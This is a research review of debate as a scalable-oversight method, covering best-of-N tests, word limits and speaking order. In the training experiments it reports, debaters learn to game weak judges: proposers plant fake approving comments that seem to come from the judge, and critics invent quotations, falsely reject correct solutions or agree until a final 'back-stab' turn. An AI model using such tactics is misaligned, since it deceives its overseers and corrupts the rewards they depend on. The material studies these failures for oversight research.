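Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to stress-test a judge. A model writes N answers, a scorer rates them, and only the highest-rated one is kept. As N grows, the kept answer more closely matches what the scorer rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. Researchers can therefore use best-of-N as an easy way to imitate training without changing the model.

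Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, applied this idea to both sides of a debate in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played proposer and critic, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge in the main experiments. The procedure for each question had five steps:

1. The proposer wrote 50 solutions, and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each. In the longest version, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
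2. The judge read each combination of solution, critique and rebuttal and gave a probability that the solution was right.
3. Working backwards from the end, the researchers gave each critique a score based on its rebuttals. They either averaged the judge's probabilities or favoured the rebuttals that worked best for the proposer.
4. They scored each solution from its critiques in the same way, except that selection now favoured the critiques that did the proposer most damage.
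5. They applied best-of-N to the solutions, using these scores, and checked how often the selected solution was really correct. They call this proposer accuracy.

The researchers could vary the strength of selection without generating new text. If they draw n times from the pool of 50 and keep the best, the solution ranked r from the bottom is chosen with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top solution has a 2 per cent chance with one draw and 18 per cent with ten. The same formula works for critiques and rebuttals. Generating the pools was expensive, at about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

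A critic can change which solution is selected. Suppose the judge gives a wrong but well-written solution a 0.8 probability of being correct and a right one 0.7. Without a critic, the wrong solution is selected. But if three critiques of the wrong solution lower its probability to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and three critiques of the right one lower it to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the right solution scores higher, whether we average the results (0.50 to 0.43) or count only the most damaging critique (0.3 to 0.1). If the critique that produced the 0.3 made a false accusation, a rebuttal could widen the gap.

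Arcadia Alignment used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. The judge had to assess the proofs by reading them. On LiveCodeBench without a critic, stronger selection made the winning programs more convincing to the judge but less often correct, which is known as judge hacking or over-fitting to the judge. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 points.

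Adding a critic reduced the over-fitting. On LiveCodeBench and Lean, the proposer won less often and was correct more often. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose. One possible reason is that the judge cannot consult the Lean library. If the critic objects that a lemma does not exist, the rebuttal prompt has the proposer answer with the lemma's name and form, and the judge has no good way to tell whether that answer is true or invented.

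The longer debates also used more text, which alone could have improved the results. As a control, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved the proposer's solutions on all three kinds of task. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than debate.

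Searching for stronger critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference to overall accuracy. A commenter who looked further into the results concluded that most of the benefit came from averaging over many critiques, and that picking the harshest mattered little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Even the "unoptimised" critic in these experiments is an average of 50 critiques, so a designer who can run only one critique and one rebuttal per answer should not expect the same gains.

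One LiveCodeBench problem shows how unreliable a single critique can be. The task was to find the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the one example in the question. One critique tested the formula with two arms of length 1, where it gives 6, but calculated the true value as 6 too and so failed to refute it. The judge gave the proposer a 0.59 probability of winning. Another critique calculated the true value as 4, and the judge's probability fell to 0. The correct answer is 5 (one move to reach the end of either arm, then four on average to reach the other), so the formula was wrong, but both critics had miscalculated. With a rebuttal, the proposer could have truthfully pointed out the successful critic's mistake while defending a wrong solution.

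These results come from only 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench. The researchers chose questions that the proposer solved in more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of attempts, to leave room for improvement. When they repeated the experiment with 30 randomly chosen questions of intermediate difficulty, they found similar trends, and rebuttals helped more on the grid puzzles.

The experiment also differed from training in ways that could matter. It selected answers to each question separately, whereas a model in training could learn a trick that works on the judge across many questions. The debaters had no private space to think, so critics often claimed several flaws that weren't real before finding one that was, and by then the judge was suspicious.

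### Five turns against two separate arguments

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replies help a judge by comparing debates between two models with arguments the models wrote separately. On 620 multiple-choice questions where the two models disagreed and one was right, weak judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B) were right 49.2 per cent of the time after reading a five-turn debate and 57.0 per cent after reading two independent five-turn arguments. Debate did better in only 4 of the 12 combinations of question set, models and judge.

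This is consistent with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that adding a second consultant did not help. In their experiments, each consultant defended its own solution and received a separate verdict. Here, the judge saw two conflicting answers to the same question, so it could tell that something was in dispute even from separate arguments. This setup worked like a debate in which both sides present a case and neither replies.

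The comparison is not quite fair to debate. Jiang and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument but report no such limit for the separate arguments, so the debates may have contained less reasoning. They also did not test shorter debates, so their result cannot show after which turn the judges began to do worse.

Five turns of interaction did help when either model could adopt the other's answer. In this collaborative version, both models looked for the point where they disagreed, and the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1 per cent. However, the models ended in agreement at least 96 per cent of the time, and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer. The gain came from the models correcting each other, and when they agreed on a wrong answer, the judges had no critic to point out the error.

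### What to measure before adding a round

These results may differ partly because the critics had different tasks. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a correct solution. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so the critic had to attack correct solutions too, and the proposer could answer only in a rebuttal. A rebuttal turn also helped a weakened judge in the training experiments of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, where the critic likewise gained when a solution was rejected. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of critic on the same questions, so this explanation is still a guess.

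Selection is also more sensitive to rebuttals than the verdict is. If a rebuttal raises the judge's probability that a solution is correct from 0.55 to 0.75, the verdict stays the same, but the solution may now rank above others in a pool of 50. So although short and full debates reach the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, the extra rounds could still improve selection or training.

A designer should first compare opening-only debate with full debate on the kind of question the protocol is for, using the same solutions and first critiques in both so that only the later turns differ. Also testing the judge with the solution alone would reveal cases like gpt-oss on maths, where the critic added nothing to what the judge could work out from the solution. If the critic must always attack, the test needs many correct solutions, because false accusations against them are the errors that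 a rebuttal can correct.

The number of changed verdicts matters as well as the overall score, since corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. If 6 per cent of verdicts change, a test with 120 questions produces about seven changes, and all seven would have to go in the same direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A test with 976 questions would produce about 59 changes, and 38 corrections against 21 new mistakes would be enough, a net gain of less than 2 percentage points.

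For selection or training, the designer also needs to record the judge's probabilities and repeat the comparison with best-of-N. If the proposer's win rate rises with N while its accuracy falls, as happened on LiveCodeBench without a critic, the judge is rewarding something other than correctness. A rebuttal round is then worth keeping only if it reverses the fall in accuracy. If it doesn't, the money might be better spent on several independent critiques, whose effects on the judge the designer can average.

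## Setting time and word limits

Debate designers have to set the length of each turn as well as the number of rounds. Limits on words or on the judge's reading time keep a debate readable and reduce the resources it needs. But they constrain a debater refuting a false claim more than the one making it, because the refutation usually takes more words.

### Asserting and refuting under equal limits

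Suppose a false claim takes 20 words to assert and 60 to refute, and each side gets one turn of 300 words. The proposer can make 15 false claims, but the critic can refute only five of them.

Suppose the proposer and the critic each get 300 words, and a claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute. The proposer can then make 15 claims, and the critic can refute only five. If one refuted claim decides the verdict, as Irving and colleagues intended, the critic needs only 60 words to win. If the judge counts unanswered claims, the critic loses, however good its five refutations are. Doubling both limits to 600 words increases the number of unanswered claims from ten to 20. To answer all 15 claims in the original debate, the critic would need 900 words.

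A longer limit therefore helps the critic only up to a point. When refuting one claim is enough, the critic needs room for one complete refutation, which would fit in 60 words but not in 50. When the judge counts unanswered claims, no limit is long enough if it is the same for both sides, so the designer has to instruct the judge differently or give the critic a longer turn.

The rule that one flaw is enough makes most sense when each claim depends on the one before. If the 15 claims are separate reasons for the same answer, refuting one leaves 14, and a sensible judge would still weigh them. The critic must also show that the claim it attacks matters to the answer. If that takes another 30 words, the shortest workable turn rises from 60 words to 90.

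With a 300-word limit, a dishonest critic can make 15 false accusations of 20 words each, and the proposer cannot answer any of them if the judge decides immediately afterwards. A lower limit would leave room for fewer such accusations, but it would also give an honest critic less room to rebut false claims.

### Human judges with little time to read

Early experiments with human judges combined short arguments with restricted reading time. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an argument for each of two answers helped people answer questions about stories they had no time to read. Most of the stories were science fiction, about 5,000 words long. Fourteen freelance writers, who could read the whole story, wrote arguments of up to 500 characters (roughly 85 words) and added one to three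 quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story, quotations and arguments, then 30 seconds to finalise a choice. The researchers also tested judges with the story and quotations but no arguments, and with the story alone. They report accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers selected the wrong answer. Judges were right 62.5 to 70.2 per cent of the time with the story alone, 72.3 to 74.0 per cent with quotations, and 67.7 to 71.7 per cent with quotations and arguments. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower with the arguments than with the quotations alone, but the researchers conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

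The evidence that too little reading time explains this result is weak. In a pilot with other judges, varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. In the main experiment, the median judge who saw arguments submitted an answer after 57 seconds, and judges who took longer were not noticeably more accurate. Parrish and colleagues accept that even two minutes may have been too short, and that judges may have rushed as much with two minutes as with one.

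The paper considers two other possible causes. The writers worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's weaknesses. Some judges also distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These judges were no more or less accurate than the rest.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested the first of these causes in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired ten writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. Under the weaker incentive, abstaining paid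 off for judges who were less than 60 per cent sure. Under the stronger one, the threshold was 75 per cent.

The table shows the percentages for the second answer. All judges could see the story and the quotations.

| Incentive to abstain | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Weaker | Yes | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Stronger | No | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
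| Stronger | Yes | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the stronger incentive, judges who committed to an answer were right 83 per cent of the time whether or not they saw arguments. Adding counter-arguments to the first arguments made little difference. Under the weaker incentive, the share of right answers fell from 72.8 to 72.2 per cent. Under the stronger one, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points for judges who saw no arguments, so a second look probably explains most of the gain.

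Parrish and colleagues suspect the reason is that some questions were unsuitable. When a question asks about a story's mood, for example, both answers may be partly defensible, and the critic has no plain falsehood to expose. Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. In a sample the researchers rated, arguments and counter-arguments each averaged more than 7 out of 10, and about nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

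Neither study varied the length of the arguments, so neither can show that a longer turn would have helped. Judges in both studies could also look things up in the story, so the arguments could help only by adding to what judges found there. When Khan and colleagues later hid the story from the judge, debate did improve accuracy. Their debates also differed in other ways, such as using AI debaters and three rounds, but the judge's access to the text may matter more than turn length.

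### Training with limited critiques

The most detailed evidence on word limits comes from training experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026). They tested whether a critic would prevent judge hacking, which they call reward hacking, in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model judge supplies the reward.

The researchers trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems, which were held back from training. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

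The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the baseline, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right without hearing from a critic. In the other, a program compared the proposer's answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The results of this training show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. In the baseline and in debate, they used the correct answers only to measure results, not to set rewards.

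The two sides in each debate split the reward according to the judge's eight votes. Both could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. The prompt gave a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and rebuttals, depending on the run. A debater that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess.

A penalty of this kind discourages extra words but does not forbid them. One more vote is worth 0.125 to the critic. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.01 for every ten extra words, a critic that wrote 50 words too many would lose 0.05 but still gain overall if those words won it a single vote. A designer who wants a firm limit has to set the penalty higher than the value of the votes that an overlong critique can win, or cut the text off.

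### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

The proposer's reward cannot reveal reward hacking, because it rises both when solutions improve and when the judge becomes easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

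TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge who is always wrong scores −1.

In the earlier example, the judge accepts 65 of 70 right answers and 15 of 30 wrong ones, so the proposer wins 80 per cent of the time and the MCC is 0.49. Later in training, the proposer has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The proposer now wins 95 per cent of the time, but the MCC has dropped to 0.15. Accuracy has fallen only from 80 to 71 per cent, which understates how little the judge's approval now depends on whether an answer is right. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward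 hacking.

In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. The proposer had learned to insert approving comments about its own work that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

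One of these solutions answers a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunchtime. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it. The proposer had assumed that the ninth letter always arrives before the rest of the typing begins. A critic could have refuted this in one sentence by pointing out that the boss might bring the letter before lunch or partway through the afternoon's typing. Allowing for this gives 704 orders.

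With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was also higher:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

Training on correct answers beat the baseline by 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points, and debate beat it by 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45 per cent, of the gap, which the researchers call the performance gap recovered. This percentage is uncertain because the 77.30 figure comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37 per cent of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57 per cent.

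Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak of the two. They warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also consider the two-point gain less important than accuracy holding up after the peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak is risky however high the peak is.

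Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

### Why critiques needed a limit

The critic won almost every debate in the runs without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to find longer text more convincing regardless of its quality. If the proposer was solving about two thirds of the problems, as it was at the start of the main runs, about two thirds of the critic's wins were rejections of correct solutions.

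A critic can easily learn to win by writing more because this trick does not depend on the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from checking answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific.

People have a milder form of this bias. In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, each ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. At that rate, an argument 40 words longer than its rival would gain about 5 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length didn't help judges identify the right answer.

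Word limits did not stop the critic from disputing correct solutions. The standard prompt told it to confirm them, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded because conceding earned no reward. Some of its late critiques identified steps the proposer had actually skipped. Others raised minor objections to the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. With a 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

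The researchers also tried restricting the proposer. In a version of the baseline without a critic, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that a judge could check it more easily in small pieces. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. A limit that steadies the critic may therefore do harm when applied to the solution, where the model has to show its working.

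### Whether the limits kept critics from explaining errors

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that word limits can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error it has noticed, but they did not measure how often this happened. Their results combine four debate runs, one at each limit (50, 100 and 150 words) and one with a different critic prompt. They say that individual runs had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy, but they give no separate figures for each limit.

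The similar peaks are weak evidence that a limit of 50 words did little harm compared with 150. If 50 words had often been too few, the run at 150 words should have done better, unless more effective bluffing cancelled out the benefit. The comparison did not test limits of 300 or 500 words, which might allow a fuller explanation without letting the critic dominate.

A short critique can expose a subtle mistake. In one example with a 100-word limit, the problem gives two sums of fractions that add up to 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer worked out a lower bound for one sum, about 3.62, and assumed that the sum could equal it. This gave a product of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that at 3.62 the equation behind the problem has only one real solution instead of the three it needs. The judge didn't have to find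 the error, but still went through several pages of calculation, much of it inconclusive, before agreeing.

Competition mathematics probably suits short critiques better than most tasks do, because one impossible value or missed case can be enough to refute an answer. In a plain-language summary of the project, Kenton and colleagues point out that much of what people want from AI is less clear-cut, such as code that is maintainable as well as able to pass its tests. A critic can report a failed test in a sentence, but to show that a program will be hard to maintain, it may have to describe several parts of the program and how they depend on each other.

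Even in mathematics, critics needed extra words to show that a faulty step changed the answer, because the judge ruled only on the answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who has spotted such a flaw may have to solve the problem to learn whether it changed the answer. If the judge ruled on the reasoning instead, a critic could often stop after pointing out the faulty step, and a shorter word limit would be enough.

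### A second limited turn for a weaker judge

If one short critique might not be enough, a designer can also add another short turn. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weakened judge. It could not reason before answering and had to keep its visible response under 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

The critic learned to exploit this judge mainly by bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold type or capitals. The word limit did not prevent this, since a false quotation takes few words. The judge's MCC still held up better under debate than under the baseline, and the proposer was more accurate.

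Adding a rebuttal improved both further, and training under the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that ordinary debate reached under the standard judge. The MCC started lower than in the standard debate but fell at about the same rate, and the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

In one of these debates, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y for which x^y = y^x. The critic urged the judge to look closely at the derivative in the solution, implying an error without naming one. The proposer explained the calculation in its rebuttal, and the judge accepted the answer. Without the rebuttal, this judge would have had to check the derivative in fewer than 50 words or trust the critic's hint.

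Some rebuttals were less sober, with the proposer using bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues tentatively call the better verdicts a good sign for extra turns, but say they had hoped both debaters would behave better.

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage. The researchers attribute this to the first critique, which had already kept the judge reliable and left little to improve. The result fits the small effect of rebuttals that Elasky and colleagues found in debates held only for a verdict. Nobody has tested whether a 100-word critique and a 100-word rebuttal work better than a single 200-word critique.

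### Critics that know the answer but cannot convince the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiments. To test whether it could have done better, Kenton and colleagues trained critics separately, using the correct answers and a fixed proposer. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong. They rewarded another only when the judge reached the correct verdict, so that critic had to defend right answers and refute wrong ones.

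The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, while the second improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong answers but struggled to learn how to convince this judge. The two rewards are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the results suggest that training a critic to be honest does not by itself make it persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first impression. A word limit that left too little space to explain would have much the same effect. They do not report varying the word limit in this experiment, so its results cannot distinguish between these causes.

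In another test, the researchers told debaters to mislead the judge. The proposer soon learned to ignore this instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic with the same instruction and a 150-word limit kept inventing errors in front of the weakened judge, which often believed it. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. A word limit can therefore let the proposer keep improving even if it doesn't stop the critic from making false accusations.

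### Telling a tight limit from a loose one

If the limit is too tight, the critic cannot finish its refutations and the judge accepts wrong answers, but if it is too loose, the critic can win by the amount it writes and the judge rejects right answers. A designer can test for both errors by running debates on questions with known answers, using the same proposals each time and changing only the length of the critique.

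The figures below are invented to show the pattern for 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Limit on the critique | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 40 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 150 words | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 400 words | 18 | 30 | 0.52 |

Raising the word limit from 50 to 150 halves the false acceptances without adding false rejections, so 50 is too tight. Raising it from 150 to 400 prevents two more false acceptances but causes 20 more false rejections, so 400 is too loose. The MCC is the same at 50 and 400 words, so a designer who looked only at that score could not tell whether to raise or lower the limit.

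A higher word limit could also increase false rejections by giving the critic room for more convincing bluffs. To test for verbosity bias separately, the designer can pad short critiques with sentences that add nothing and see whether the judge rejects more answers. If so, the judge is biased toward longer critiques, and a better judge or clearer instructions may allow a longer limit.

When the judge accepts a false answer, the designer should also check whether the critic missed the error. If the critic reasons in private first, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the designer can read that reasoning. A critic that found the error but left out a step the judge needed should get more words. If the critique was complete and the judge still accepted the answer, more words are unlikely to help. Designers should be especially careful about raising the limit on a final turn, because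 the critic can also use the extra words for accusations it has saved until nobody can reply.

For training, the designer has to repeat these tests as the debaters change. A limit that works for a critic that still concedes may be too high once the critic has learned that conceding never helps it win. The designer can't detect this from the critic's win rate alone, because the rate can stay level while both debaters change tactics. Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by pairing debaters from different stages of training. In their run with a 100-word limit, later critics beat the same proposer more often than earlier ones did during roughly the first quarter of training, but after that the improvement was no longer consistent. A critic that stops improving while its opponent still makes mistakes may need more space, which the designer can test by raising the limit from that point.

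## Deciding the speaking order and who speaks last

A designer has to choose the speaking order as well as the length of each turn. The order determines who speaks last and how soon each side can respond to the other before the final turn. In the clearest example so far of a model learning to exploit the order, the critic spoke last and used its position to defeat correct proposals, so a dishonest proposer who speaks last is not the only concern.

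### What a critic can answer under each order

With sequential turns, a critic that speaks second in every round can always answer the latest claim, and it also speaks last. If the critic speaks first, the proposer gets both advantages. With simultaneous turns, the critic has to wait a round before it can answer a new claim, but the proposer cannot tailor a reply to the critic's latest attack within the same round.

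Suppose the debaters take simultaneous turns, and in the first round the proposer recommends a medical treatment and cites a trial with 40 patients. In the second round, the critic objects that 40 patients are too few, while the proposer, anticipating this objection, cites a trial with 4,000 patients. The critic has attacked evidence that the proposer no longer needs, and it cannot discuss the larger trial until the third round, or at all if the debate ends after two. If the turns were sequential and the proposer went first, the critic would read about the larger trial before writing its second turn. It could then point out, for example, that those patients had a different disease.

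In a three-round debate with simultaneous turns, each debater has two turns in which to respond to the other. With sequential turns, the first speaker still has two but the second has three, which gives the second speaker an extra chance to attack. Simultaneous turns treat the sides equally, but more claims reach the judge without a reply because both debaters' final turns go unanswered. In a sequential debate, only the second speaker's final turn goes unanswered.

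Judges still read simultaneous speeches in some order. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, for example, always placed the same debater's speech first in the transcript. Khan and colleagues recommend having the judge consider each question twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the amount of judging. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried both orders, accuracy did not change significantly. Their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other formats, but the researchers concluded that randomising the position was enough. Swapping does not work on a finished sequential debate, because it would put a reply before the speech it answers.

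### Comparisons of the two orders

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous turns as a small part of a study with nine sets of 128 questions, ranging from reading comprehension to university-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. They thought the debater who spoke last might have an advantage, but they found no significant difference between the two formats and took this as a sign that the asymmetry in sequential turns was unimportant.

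Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reached the same conclusion with 100 school mathematics problems. The debaters were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some of them with a calculator, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured how much more a debater gains by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. With the scoring rule they used, this comes to

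score = 2 × (p_true − p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives a debater's answer when that answer is true, and p_false is the probability it gives when the answer is false. A perfect judge would score 2, and a judge that could not tell true answers from false ones would score 0. Without hearing any debate, this judge scored 1.235.

| Order | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
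| Sequential | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous | 1.383 | 1.423 |

The largest difference in the table, 0.057, amounts to about 3 percentage points in the gap between the two probabilities. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and warn that the problems may have been too simple for the debate format to matter.

A judge could favour the later speaker without affecting either of these measures. If a judge would normally be right 75 per cent of the time, and speaking later raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 points, the judge will be right 85 per cent of the time when the true side speaks later and 65 per cent when it speaks earlier. Average accuracy is still 75 per cent if each side speaks later equally often. The score in the table would also miss a fixed bonus for speaking later, because the bonus would add the same amount to p_true and p_false and the subtraction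 would remove it. These two experiments therefore suggest only that the order makes no large difference to how well judges separate true from false on average. They give little reason to think that judges ignore who spoke last.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) counted wins by speaking position and found a bias towards the later speaker. They used 145 questions with no agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should overlook cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another, with three turns of about 200 words per debater, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

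Each of the six pairings of models held 290 sequential debates. If the judge were unbiased and the sides evenly matched, the later speaker would win about 145 of them, and 163 or more wins would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The later speaker won far more often than expected by chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the later speaker's extra opportunity to attack and to a final word that the opponent has no chance to rebut.

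The later speaker may also have won partly because it had the side that language models find more convincing. The model that spoke first chose its side after reading a description of a fictional judge whose opinions conflicted with its own. It often picked the side that this judge would like, although the real judge model had instructions to be objective. The later speaker defended the other side, which was often the one the first speaker's model had originally preferred. Carro and colleagues found that models argued more persuasively for positions they believed in, and that the judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever defended it, on average in 86 per cent of the sequential debates. The researchers repeated each debate with the other model choosing and opening, but if both models chose the side that the fictional judge would like, the later speaker got the opposite side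 both times.

The order also changed how the debaters ranked. In Elo ratings, the system used in chess, GPT-4o was 6 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential debates and 53 points ahead in simultaneous ones, a lead that corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns in their 2026 experiments with human and model judges because of the bias they had found.

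A designer can check for such a bias by assigning the true answer to each position equally often and reporting accuracy separately for each. In the invented example above, the report would then show 85 and 65 per cent instead of only the average of 75. It is also best to debate every question in both orders. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had the true side speak first in two of their four detective stories and second in the other two, so any difference in their human judges' accuracy between the two orders could come from the stories themselves.

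*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) examines speaking order in a different set-up, where three models sought a consensus and settled the answer by majority vote, with no separate judge. The strongest model prevailed in 80 per cent of disagreements when it spoke first and 59 per cent when it spoke last.

### Why untrained debaters may waste the last word

None of the debaters in these comparisons had been trained under the rules of the debate. To benefit most from speaking last, a debater has to save an argument it could have used earlier, look weaker in the meantime, and use the argument once its opponent can no longer respond. A model that has never been rewarded for winning debates has little reason to do this and will probably raise its best objection as soon as it finds one. Its earlier training may also interfere. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that their debaters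 had been trained to be honest, which could hamper the one defending a false answer.

Who speaks last also matters little when the later speeches hardly affect the judge, as in the debates that Elasky and colleagues held only to get a verdict.

Reinforcement learning can change both conditions. If a critic happens to save its objection for the end in a few debates and wins slightly more often than usual, training can gradually make this its normal strategy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that training could also have a more benign effect. Extra turns had not helped their judges, but might become useful if debaters learned to respond better to what their opponents had just said.

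### A critic that agreed until its final turn

Lennie Wells and colleagues, working in a research programme for AI safety called MATS, trained debaters in 2026 and saw the less benign outcome. They used proposer-critic debates about competition mathematics, with harder problems from a public collection called MATH. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, learned both roles by self-play. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and in other runs it was the same Qwen model as the debaters. The researchers compared two protocols:

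- in the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, and the judge decided
- in the four-turn version, the proposer could rebut the critique, and the critic then gave a final response before the verdict

The critic spoke last in both. It was rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposal was wrong, not for being honest. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, which they expected to do worst, and another on the correct answers, which they expected to do best.

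Proposers improved in every run. With the weak judge, both debate versions produced proposers that were more accurate than those trained without a critic, but less accurate than those trained on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise almost all correct solutions at the start.

In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. With the stronger judge, these false rejections increased more slowly and by less.

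The researchers read the debates and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or short of a proper proof. They call this a spurious-critique strategy. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab strategy, and the weak judge could not resist it.

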